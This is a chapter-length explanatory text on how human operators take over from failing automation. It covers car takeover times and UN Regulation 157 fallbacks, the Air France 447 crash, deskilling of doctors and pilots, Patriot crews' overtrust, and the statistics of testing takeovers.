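An operator may weigh the consequences of intervening differently from the organisation. Suppose that stopping a production line unnecessarily costs the company 50, but the operator expects so much criticism that they treat the stop as if it cost 300. With a loss of 1,000 at stake and an intervention that is certain to work, the operator's threshold for intervening rises from 4.8% to 23%. The operator will then ignore many warnings that the company would want someone to act on.

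Dekker and Woods found several pressures against intervening early in air traffic control. Early restrictions delay flights, add to the controller's own work and annoy pilots and airlines, who are reluctant to give up authority unless they can see the need. Technical uncertainty can also delay intervention. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, including Hoogovens in the Netherlands, where supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing. The supervisors did not know how a manual intervention would interact with the automatic corrections, so they often let problems grow. Herrmann adds that people avoid an emergency stop if restarting the system is slow and expensive.

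Experience may not correct these habits. An operator who intervenes late and narrowly avoids an accident will probably intervene earlier next time. But when an early intervention works, no accident happens, and nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. According to Dekker and Woods, after enough of these early interventions the operator may gradually go back to waiting, until the next close call. Managers have the same problem, because they can see what each stop costs but not the accidents it prevented.

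Herrmann argues that many employees will reject an AI's result, such as an instruction to replace a pump, only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. One way to do this is to judge each stop by what the operator knew at the time, not by whether the trouble turned out to be real. At a threshold of 4.8%, even a perfect operator will make many unneeded stops, and a manager who treats each one as an error in effect tells operators to wait longer. Recording the reasons for each intervention, as Herrmann recommends, would give managers a better basis for judging stops and help them notice when operators keep making the same correction because the machine needs to change.

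## Taking control after a failure

An operator who takes over must deal with the situation as it is at that moment. A driver, for example, might take over a car travelling at 100 km/h in a lane that is about to close. The driver has to work out what is happening and respond effectively in the time available.

### From the warning to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while the person behind the wheel watches a film. The car detects roadworks that it can't handle and issues a takeover request, a signal that the person must assume control. A good takeover then has six stages:

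1. **Noticing:** the driver hears a chime and feels the seat vibrate.
2. **Looking:** the driver's eyes move from the film to the road and the mirrors.
3. **Understanding:** the lane closes ahead, and another car is coming up fast in the next lane.
4. **Choosing:** it is safer to brake and move over behind that car than in front of it.
5. **Acting:** the driver takes the wheel, brakes, signals and steers.
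6. **Stabilising:** the driver settles into the new lane at a suitable speed and distance from other traffic.

The stages overlap, and people do not always complete them in this order. For example, a driver can take hold of the wheel well before understanding what is happening.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in cars that drive themselves under some conditions. They separate physical readiness, such as having hands back on the wheel, from the first conscious steering or braking. Two studies they cite found that the time to physical readiness hardly changed from one situation to another. Grabbing the wheel therefore seems to be closer to a reflex, since drivers who needed to understand the road first would presumably take longer when it was more complicated. Hands on the wheel show little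 more than that the driver has noticed the request to take over.

Conscious steering is better evidence that a driver understands the situation, but it doesn't prove it either, because someone can steer on purpose and still swerve into the path of a car they haven't seen.

### Announced, sudden and silent failures

How hard a takeover is depends partly on how the machine stops doing its job.

| | Announced handover | Sudden disconnection | Silent failure |
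|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A car requests a takeover before it reaches roadworks | An autopilot switches off and an alarm sounds | A car stops following a bend, but its display looks normal |
| What the machine does meanwhile | Keeps driving | Little or nothing | Continues, wrongly |
| What the operator must do | Understand the situation before the deadline | Take control at once and find out why while in control | Discover that something is wrong |

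After a sudden disconnection, the operator has to act before understanding the cause, without the chance that an announced handover gives to go through the stages in order. The best first action in that case is usually one that is safe whatever the cause, such as holding the present course and speed if the surroundings allow it.

A silent failure can use up all the time available to take over before the operator notices anything. If a car following a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 100 km/h stops steering and goes straight on, it drifts a metre sideways in 1.6 seconds, over the first 45 metres. That is about enough to cross the lane marking. Even a driver watching the road would struggle to respond in time, and a driver watching a film could not.

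Some failures are effectively silent because the warning comes too late for a person to act on it. In the Tempe crash, the test car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

Most driving experiments measure takeover time from the moment of the request, so their results apply to announced handovers. If the automation fails without alerting the driver, designers would have to add the time the driver takes to notice the failure, which depends on how closely the driver was monitoring.

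### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its range. Their review compares two large collections of results, one from the research literature, where simulators are common, and one from car manufacturers.

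| Source | Takeovers | Range of mean times | Average of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research literature | 520 cases | 0.69 to 19.79 seconds | 2.72 seconds |
| Four manufacturers' cars | 1,143 cases | 0.83 to 3.10 seconds | 1.14 seconds |

The two collections differ in too many ways to show whether being on a real road makes people take over faster. The manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, whereas many experiments give people something else to do. Danger may also make people react faster on a road than in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Neither collection shows how quickly an ordinary owner would respond after an hour of watching films.

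The effect of other activities depends on the activity and what is happening on the road. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and others that the review cites, younger and older drivers took over in light or heavy traffic, some during a phone conversation. The figures here are averages of the two age groups.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No other activity | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
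| Phone conversation | 2.7 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Heavy traffic added about a second, and the conversation added a tenth or two of a second. But a conversation leaves the driver's eyes free. In another study in the review, the drivers were reading, and younger drivers averaged 3.6 seconds and older drivers 4.3. That situation was also less urgent, which may explain some of the difference.

The choice of signal can save some time. In a third study, people watching a video took 2.4 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 1.9 seconds when the car also vibrated, and a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that half second.

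Drivers also tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. In a 2024 experiment, they took an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds available, 3.0 when they had 7, and 3.5 when they had 11, but the average fell to 3.1 when they had 15. A slower response can be a good sign, because the driver may be using the extra time to look around. A designer who judges a takeover request by how fast people react might choose one that startles them into acting too soon.

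### How well they drive afterwards

Drivers who have little time to take over tend to respond fast and badly. Liang and colleagues describe overreactions in such cases, which can themselves cause an accident. Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds, but the researchers who made this time budget popular found that drivers still had poor situation awareness with it. Others doubt that 7 seconds is enough for most drivers on real roads.

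In the 11 studies the review lists, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of those studies, they recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tried, so an even longer one might have been better.

Liang and colleagues argue that results get worse again when the time budget is too long, because the handover becomes inefficient and drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They have not yet quantified this relationship. They judge results by comfort as well as safety, and they expect safety to remain high when the budget is long. Apart from the danger that drivers will ignore the request, the case against long budgets is mostly about convenience. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

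Researchers also disagree about what counts as good driving after a takeover. Some measure the shortest time to collision, which is how many seconds the car was from a crash at its closest. A driver can score well on this by braking violently, which is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after drivers first use the controls. In a simulator, 38 drivers heard a spoken request to take control, then met either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before the request, they had been having a conversation, doing an auditory memory task, or doing nothing else. The researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first use of the controls until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard.

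Drivers took about 15 seconds to complete the manoeuvre when the hazard was a pedestrian and 9 seconds when it was a crashed vehicle. Both times are several times longer than a typical takeover time, so a driver who has begun to steer or brake may still be far from finished. Stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than driving around a wreck, so the longer manoeuvres were not necessarily worse. But drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more.

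The conversation and the memory task did not significantly change how long the manoeuvre took, though the experiment could not rule out an effect of around two seconds. Drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding, perhaps because the task had kept them alert. Neither activity required them to look away from the road, and Azimi and colleagues cite other research in which reading led to slower and less stable takeovers than listening did, so their result does not justify letting drivers read or watch films.

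### Setting the time budget for slow drivers

Takeover times are usually skewed, because nobody can respond instantly but some people take far longer than average. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the median takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. The share of drivers who need longer than a budget of *t* seconds is then

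share too slow = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 7 seconds, ln(7 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5 is about 1.69, and 4.5% of the curve lies above that. The next table gives the result for several budgets, with the distance the car covers at 100 km/h.

| Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 seconds (the average takeover time) | 94 metres | 40% |
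| 5 seconds | 139 metres | 15% |
| 7 seconds | 194 metres | 4.5% |
| 10 seconds | 278 metres | 0.8% |
| 15 seconds | 417 metres | 0.06% |

Designers have to base the time budget on the slowest drivers, because those drivers will crash if it is too short. A budget set at the average would leave two drivers in five without enough time. To include 99% of drivers, the budget has to be 9.6 seconds, almost three times the average.

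After 9.6 seconds, those drivers have only made their first conscious input and still have to carry out the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. If every driver needs those 4 seconds, a 10-second budget leaves 6 for the takeover itself, which is too short for about 8% of drivers. Including 99% of them would take 13.6 seconds, in which the car travels 378 metres.

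These figures are invented. A designer would have to measure the real distribution, which is difficult because the drivers who matter most are rare. In an experiment with 50 people, there is a 60% chance that none of them belongs to the slowest 1%. Simulator studies of that size can estimate the median well but provide very little information about the slow tail. A designer can fit a curve to the data and extend it, but the result depends on the choice of curve.

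Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation, and add a buffer. For example, if a camera detects that the driver is looking down, the car could issue the takeover request earlier. This is sensible, but the prediction needs to allow for a slow response as well as the most likely one. The car can only give the driver more time if it detects the problem from further away or slows down. Travelling 278 metres takes 10 seconds at 100 km/h and almost 17 seconds at 60 km/h.

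### What the car does if nobody responds

However long the budget is, some drivers will not respond, because they are asleep or ill. The car then needs a fallback.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out such a fallback for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The sequence could be as follows for a car that holds 100 km/h until the fallback begins.

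| Time since the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The car gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its own screen |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 111 metres | The car escalates the request and adds a vibration or another warning the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 278 metres | If the driver has not responded, the car switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop |
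| About 17 seconds | 374 metres | The car comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

The car normally aims to brake no harder than that, so stopping may take longer. When the car knows about something in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough that it can stop before getting there if nobody responds. When something unexpected appears, such as a fallen load, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects it.

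The system must keep driving throughout the 10 seconds, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. It may also slow down. In an experiment, the automation may stop working when the time budget ends, but under this rule a driver who needs 12 seconds to take over finds the car already braking.

The protection is weakest after the most severe failures. If the car or its lane keeping system has a severe fault, the regulation allows the car to begin stopping immediately. The car might no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

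Stopping can be unsafe, particularly in a motorway lane. The regulation therefore requires the car to choose the lowest-risk stopping place it can reach. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the fallback, for example to get to the hard shoulder.

The regulation requires a driver to do more than hold the wheel to complete a takeover. While a request is active, the system switches off if the driver holds the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering or braking firmly enough while holding the wheel. A driver who looks at the road may not understand what is happening there, but the attention check excludes someone who grabs the wheel while looking at a phone.

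Once the lane keeping system is off, emergency braking stays on, but the car must not switch automatically to weaker assistance that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise a driver might think the car is doing more than it is.

The car also has to check beforehand that someone is available to take over. If it has not detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request. A driver who faints could therefore travel for up to 55 seconds, or 1.5 kilometres at 100 km/h, before the car begins to stop, which is tolerable only because the car can drive itself for that long.

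These details come from the version that took effect in January 2023, and regulators have kept amending it. By July 2026 they were considering the seventh supplement, which deals with national traffic rules and consultation between approval authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Designers should check the latest consolidated text before relying on the numbers.

A UN forum adopted separate rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new regulation as number 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. The regulation will enter into force for every party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out (United Nations, 2026).

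### Air France 447

An aircraft cannot stop in flight when its automation fails, so the fallback is often the crew. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots in the cockpit while he rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs what followed.

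| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot flying says "I have the controls" and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot flying selects full thrust but goes on pulling the nose up |
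| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, and everyone on board dies |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. The crew never did this decisively, and the BEA concluded that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

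The copilot took the controls almost at once, which was an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving research, but the crew had trouble understanding the failure. The disconnection was much more noticeable than the faulty airspeed, so they knew that something was wrong before they knew what. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings differed, but they didn't display this to the crew. The copilots saw only messages about the consequences, including one that gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

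The flight computers normally prevent this type of aircraft from stalling, but without reliable airspeeds they had also switched to a mode that lacks this protection. The copilot who was monitoring read out the change. The copilot flying may not have understood what it meant, and may have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

Some of the information was misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's movements, disappeared and came back several times, and at one point indicated that the nose should go up. The shaking of the stalled aircraft may have felt like flying too fast. Later, the stall warning also became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the measurement of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the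 warning sounded again. At least twice, the copilot apparently responded by pulling the nose back up.

Nobody knows why the copilot pulled up and kept pulling up. The BEA suggests several possible reasons, including surprise, concentration on keeping the wings level, and an earlier wish to climb out of the clouds. It is easier to explain why the other copilot did not correct the mistake. One pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the small sidestick, and the other copilot was busy trying to identify the fault. That copilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but then returned to the messages.

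The AF 447 crew had far more time than any driver in the experiments. The continuous stall warning took 46 seconds to begin, and the original fault lasted about a minute at most. If the copilots had held roughly the same pitch and thrust during that minute, the aircraft would very probably have kept flying. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and stayed close to their flight path, but they too had generally not applied the emergency manoeuvre for this fault, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The AF 447 crew's confusion was therefore not unusual, but the large, sustained nose-up inputs led to the crash.

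More broadly, BEA concludes that designers assume a crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. If the crew can't steady the aircraft, they can't diagnose the fault either, because the aircraft's movements set off new alarms and demand all their attention. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. An extra message about airspeed might have helped, but the crew would have had to notice it over that noise.

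BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, which would have shown the crew directly that they were stalling. Disconnection could also be made less sudden. In principle, an autopilot that loses its airspeed readings could use the sensors that still work to hold the last safe pitch and thrust for a while, giving the crew something closer to an announced handover. Designers would have to be confident that those sensors were right and that holding steady was safe in the conditions. The copilots had also never practised flying by hand at high altitude after losing their airspeed readings.

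### Giving control back to the machine

An operator who has dealt with a failure may want to hand the task back to the automation quickly, especially after a stressful few minutes. Handing it back makes sense only if the automation is working and can handle the situation, and the operator knows what it will do next.

A reading can return to normal while the fault remains. On the Air France flight, the airspeeds became valid again and then invalid once more as the stall developed. The operator should know why the machine failed or, if that isn't possible, have some independent evidence that it is working. A controller might compare the software's next few proposals with the radar before letting it send instructions again.

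Before the operator hands control back, the process also has to be within the automation's limits. An autopilot built for normal flight may be no use in a stall, even with perfect sensors. A driver who has taken over for roadworks should wait until they end before switching the system back on, because switching it on in each clear stretch means having to take over again at the next set of works. If one takeover in 100 goes wrong and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five goes wrong is almost 5%.

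Automation should normally regain control only when the operator deliberately gives it back. On the Air France flight, the autopilot and automatic thrust would have stayed off until the crew switched them on. But the flight director reappeared by itself whenever its inputs became valid, sometimes in a different mode. BEA thought its return made it more credible to the crew, and questioned whether it should reappear automatically. Emergency braking is an exception. It can resume by itself after a driver has suspended it, because it acts only when a collision is close.

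The United Nations regulation on lane keeping takes a similar approach. The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and it will start only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, and a self-check finds no fault that affects safety. If the car stopped because nobody responded, the driver must also restart the engine before using the system again. A driver who slept through a takeover request therefore can't reactivate the system just by pressing a button, but restarting the engine doesn't make them less tired.

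The machine may need an update too, because the person has changed things while it was not in control. Suppose an air traffic controller takes a flight back from the software and tells the pilot by radio to climb. If the controller then returns the flight to the software without entering the climb, the software may plan around an altitude the aircraft is about to leave. Similarly, if a user has repaired three files by hand, a coding agent's record of the project is out of date, and it may undo the repairs. The user should have it read the changed files and produce a new plan before it edits anything.

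## Training operators and testing whether they can take over

Operators can only take over a task that they still know how to do. When a machine does the task every day, they get less practice and may lose some of their skill. Training can slow this loss, but an organisation has to make the machine fail and watch what its operators do to find out whether they can still take over.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

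The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for marking possible growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The main analysis compared unaided examinations, 795 from about three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

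The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they had the software, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths.

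But the patients and the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busier doctors may have spent less time on it.

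The examinations that did use AI give further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%. Both lower figures could be explained by a change in patients, more hurried examinations, or a loss of skill that the software only partly offset. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, but with so few cases a modest decline could have gone undetected.

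*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for this question. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

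| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. However, the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Both results could be right if using AI mainly makes doctors worse at spotting tiny growths.

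*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 patients over three years at a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and called that result an early signal. The other two studies make it look weaker. The Polish result is still a good reason for hospitals to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but its six percentage points are not a reliable measure of how much skill AI removes.

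### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two of the pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, with few serious deviations from course. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Most knew how to operate the older equipment, but forgot to check the chart, work out where they were and prepare for what came next.

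Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more of these errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills as long as they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and no tests from earlier in these pilots' careers, so some may never have been good at navigation.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. This result is probably compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding that manual skills last, because that study counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. Pilots can become less precise without making errors that large.

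Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did, so an airline can't assume that its most senior pilots are the best prepared for a takeover. It also can't rely on pilots' own judgement of their skill. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed that they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline licence.

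Casner and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to pilots who had mastered manual flying. Someone who learns a job with the automation already in place may develop much less manual skill.

### Keeping skills in use

The obvious remedy is to schedule periods when people work without the machine. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend this for doctors, either during routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Otherwise, good results with AI could hide a decline in what doctors can do alone.

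The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that time without AI is enough to preserve doctors' skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, which is far more unaided practice than a hospital would normally schedule. If their skill really fell, it fell despite that practice. Doctors who miss a growth usually don't find out, so they can't learn from it. The software could hide its marks until the doctor has finished inspecting a section of the bowel, and then show anything the doctor overlooked. The doctor would get practice and feedback, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. This idea is untested. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said there is no established solution to deskilling yet (Scientific American, 2026).

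Aviation regulators encourage manual practice too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers it in a circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022). In a draft described by Niles in *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, the FAA said that airlines should give pilots suitable opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The recommendations in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), are not mandatory.

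Airlines don't always make manual flying practice easy. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of about two dozen airlines, in which respondents said many carriers discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers on board. Pilots also avoid it because they fear that a small deviation will show up in the airline's monitoring data. An airline could reduce that fear by treating small deviations during declared practice as training data. The survey covers few airlines and comes from a training company, so it is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of how common they are.

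Practice has to include the part of the job that the machine normally does. A pilot who moves the controls to follow the flight director is flying by hand, but the computer is still working out where to go. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. Similarly, controllers who read the software's instructions aloud to pilots are not practising how to separate aircraft, because they are not finding the solution themselves.

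In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write that automation can reduce how often crew members work together, so their ability to coordinate may also fade. A crew that will have to take over together should therefore practise together.

### Practising with machines that fail

Operators also need to experience automation failures during training. Hawley and colleagues cite advice that training should cover how reliable the automation is, why it fails and which situations make failure more likely. Telling people about failures may be less effective than letting them experience some. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who met some of the program's rare failures during training were later less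 complacent and checked its advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything they should have.

In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose airlines had them practise dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled instrument failures no better than other pilots. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those and little else. Instructors can vary the cause, the timing and the first symptom so that trainees have to work out what is wrong.

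Hawley and colleagues point out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Operators can still practise responses that help with many faults, such as steadying the process first and comparing a suspicious reading with an independent one.

Adjustable automation makes this practice easier because operators can do part of the job themselves on a quiet day and let the machine do more when they are busy. Hawley and colleagues also recommend teaching manual operation before automatic operation, because people who know how to do the task have a basis for judging the machine's work.

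### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

Training can also make operators worse at supervising. The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically, while a crew monitors it and can override it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The US think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

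In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It concentrated on recognising generic threats and did not teach them enough about identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

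The US Defense Science Board's review of Patriot also found that training had taught operators to trust the software. That trust makes some sense during a heavy missile attack, when most fast-moving objects are hostile and a crew has only seconds. In Iraq, however, the board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft, even a low rate of misclassification would produce far more false alarms than the crews' exercises had prepared them for.

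In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked researchers to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes the general's concern about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". The crews had done what they had learned to do, though better vigilance might have helped. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and attributes differences in automation bias partly to training and policy. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

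It is unclear from these incidents how much training was to blame, because the misclassification and problems identifying friendly aircraft also contributed. But the incidents do suggest checking how many of the alarms in any training programme are real. If nearly all of them are, trainees learn that accepting alarms is the right thing to do. Exercises should therefore include false alarms at a realistic rate, even if that means many sessions in which the correct decision is not to fire.

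### How to test a takeover

A certificate shows that an operator has completed a course. It takes a test to show whether operators can take over, and a useful one would follow these rules:

1. Decide before the first trial what counts as a miss, including the time budget.
2. Choose participants from the people who will do the job, with their usual training and range of experience. Test pilots and the system's own developers will probably do too well.
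3. Don't tell participants that the machine is going to fail. They can consent to a study that withholds some details, and the researchers can explain everything afterwards.
4. Let the machine work normally for a long time first, preferably for more than half an hour, and vary when the failure comes. Some sessions should contain no failure.
5. Test silent failures as well as announced handovers and sudden disconnections, and report the results separately.
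6. Reproduce everything that the operator would see, hear and feel, including misleading alarms.
7. Include unusual situations that the machine handles correctly. Otherwise, someone who always intervenes will get a perfect score.
8. Record when the operator notices the problem, what they do first, how long the recovery takes and how the situation ends.

Casner and colleagues did several of these things when they tested how the 747 pilots handled instrument failures. They disabled the warnings for such failures without telling the pilots. They then made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator and finally blocked the sensors that measure airspeed.

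| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

The pilots detected almost all the faults, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, and 15 came close enough to a stall with the faulty airspeed reading to set off the warning. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. A test of detection alone would not have measured these errors. Most pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the copilot on Air France 447.

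The experiment tested supervision imperfectly. Each pilot met three failures, so the second and third were probably less surprising than the first. During normal flight, a researcher also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking, which may have kept them more alert. But the copilot had instructions not to point out problems, and a real one might have helped.

### How many trials are enough?

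Suppose a company tests 60 operators and all of them take over successfully. That looks convincing, but the test could have missed a fairly common problem. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

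If operators take over successfully in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, *p*, is 4.9%. If one operator in 20 would fail to take over, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing a perfect result. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of *p*. Even if all 16 pilots in the 747 experiment had performed perfectly, the true miss rate could have been as high as 17%, at the same confidence level.

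The table gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than 5% or 1%.

| Misses during the test | For a miss rate of at most 5% | For a miss rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 trials | 299 trials |
| 1 | 93 trials | 473 trials |
| 2 | 124 trials | 628 trials |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 299 trials, sees a miss and then adds trials until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

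The test should also allow for bad luck. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss, so a good system would usually fail. A larger test that allows a few misses gives such a system a better chance of passing.

These numbers assume that each trial provides new information. Testing ten people six times each is cheaper than testing 60 people once, but someone who misses the first failure is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians can adjust for this with the formula

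effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation measures how similar one person's results are. If it is 0.3, the 60 trials are worth only 60 ÷ 2.5 = 24 independent ones. With no misses, the true miss rate could then be almost 12%. Repeated trials have another disadvantage that the formula does not cover, which is that people start to expect a failure after the first one.

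Mixing different failures causes a similar problem. If the company divides its 60 trials equally among five kinds of failure, it has 12 trials of each. Even if operators miss none of the 12, their true miss rate for that kind could be as high as 22%. A company that is most worried about silent failures should use most of its trials to test for them.

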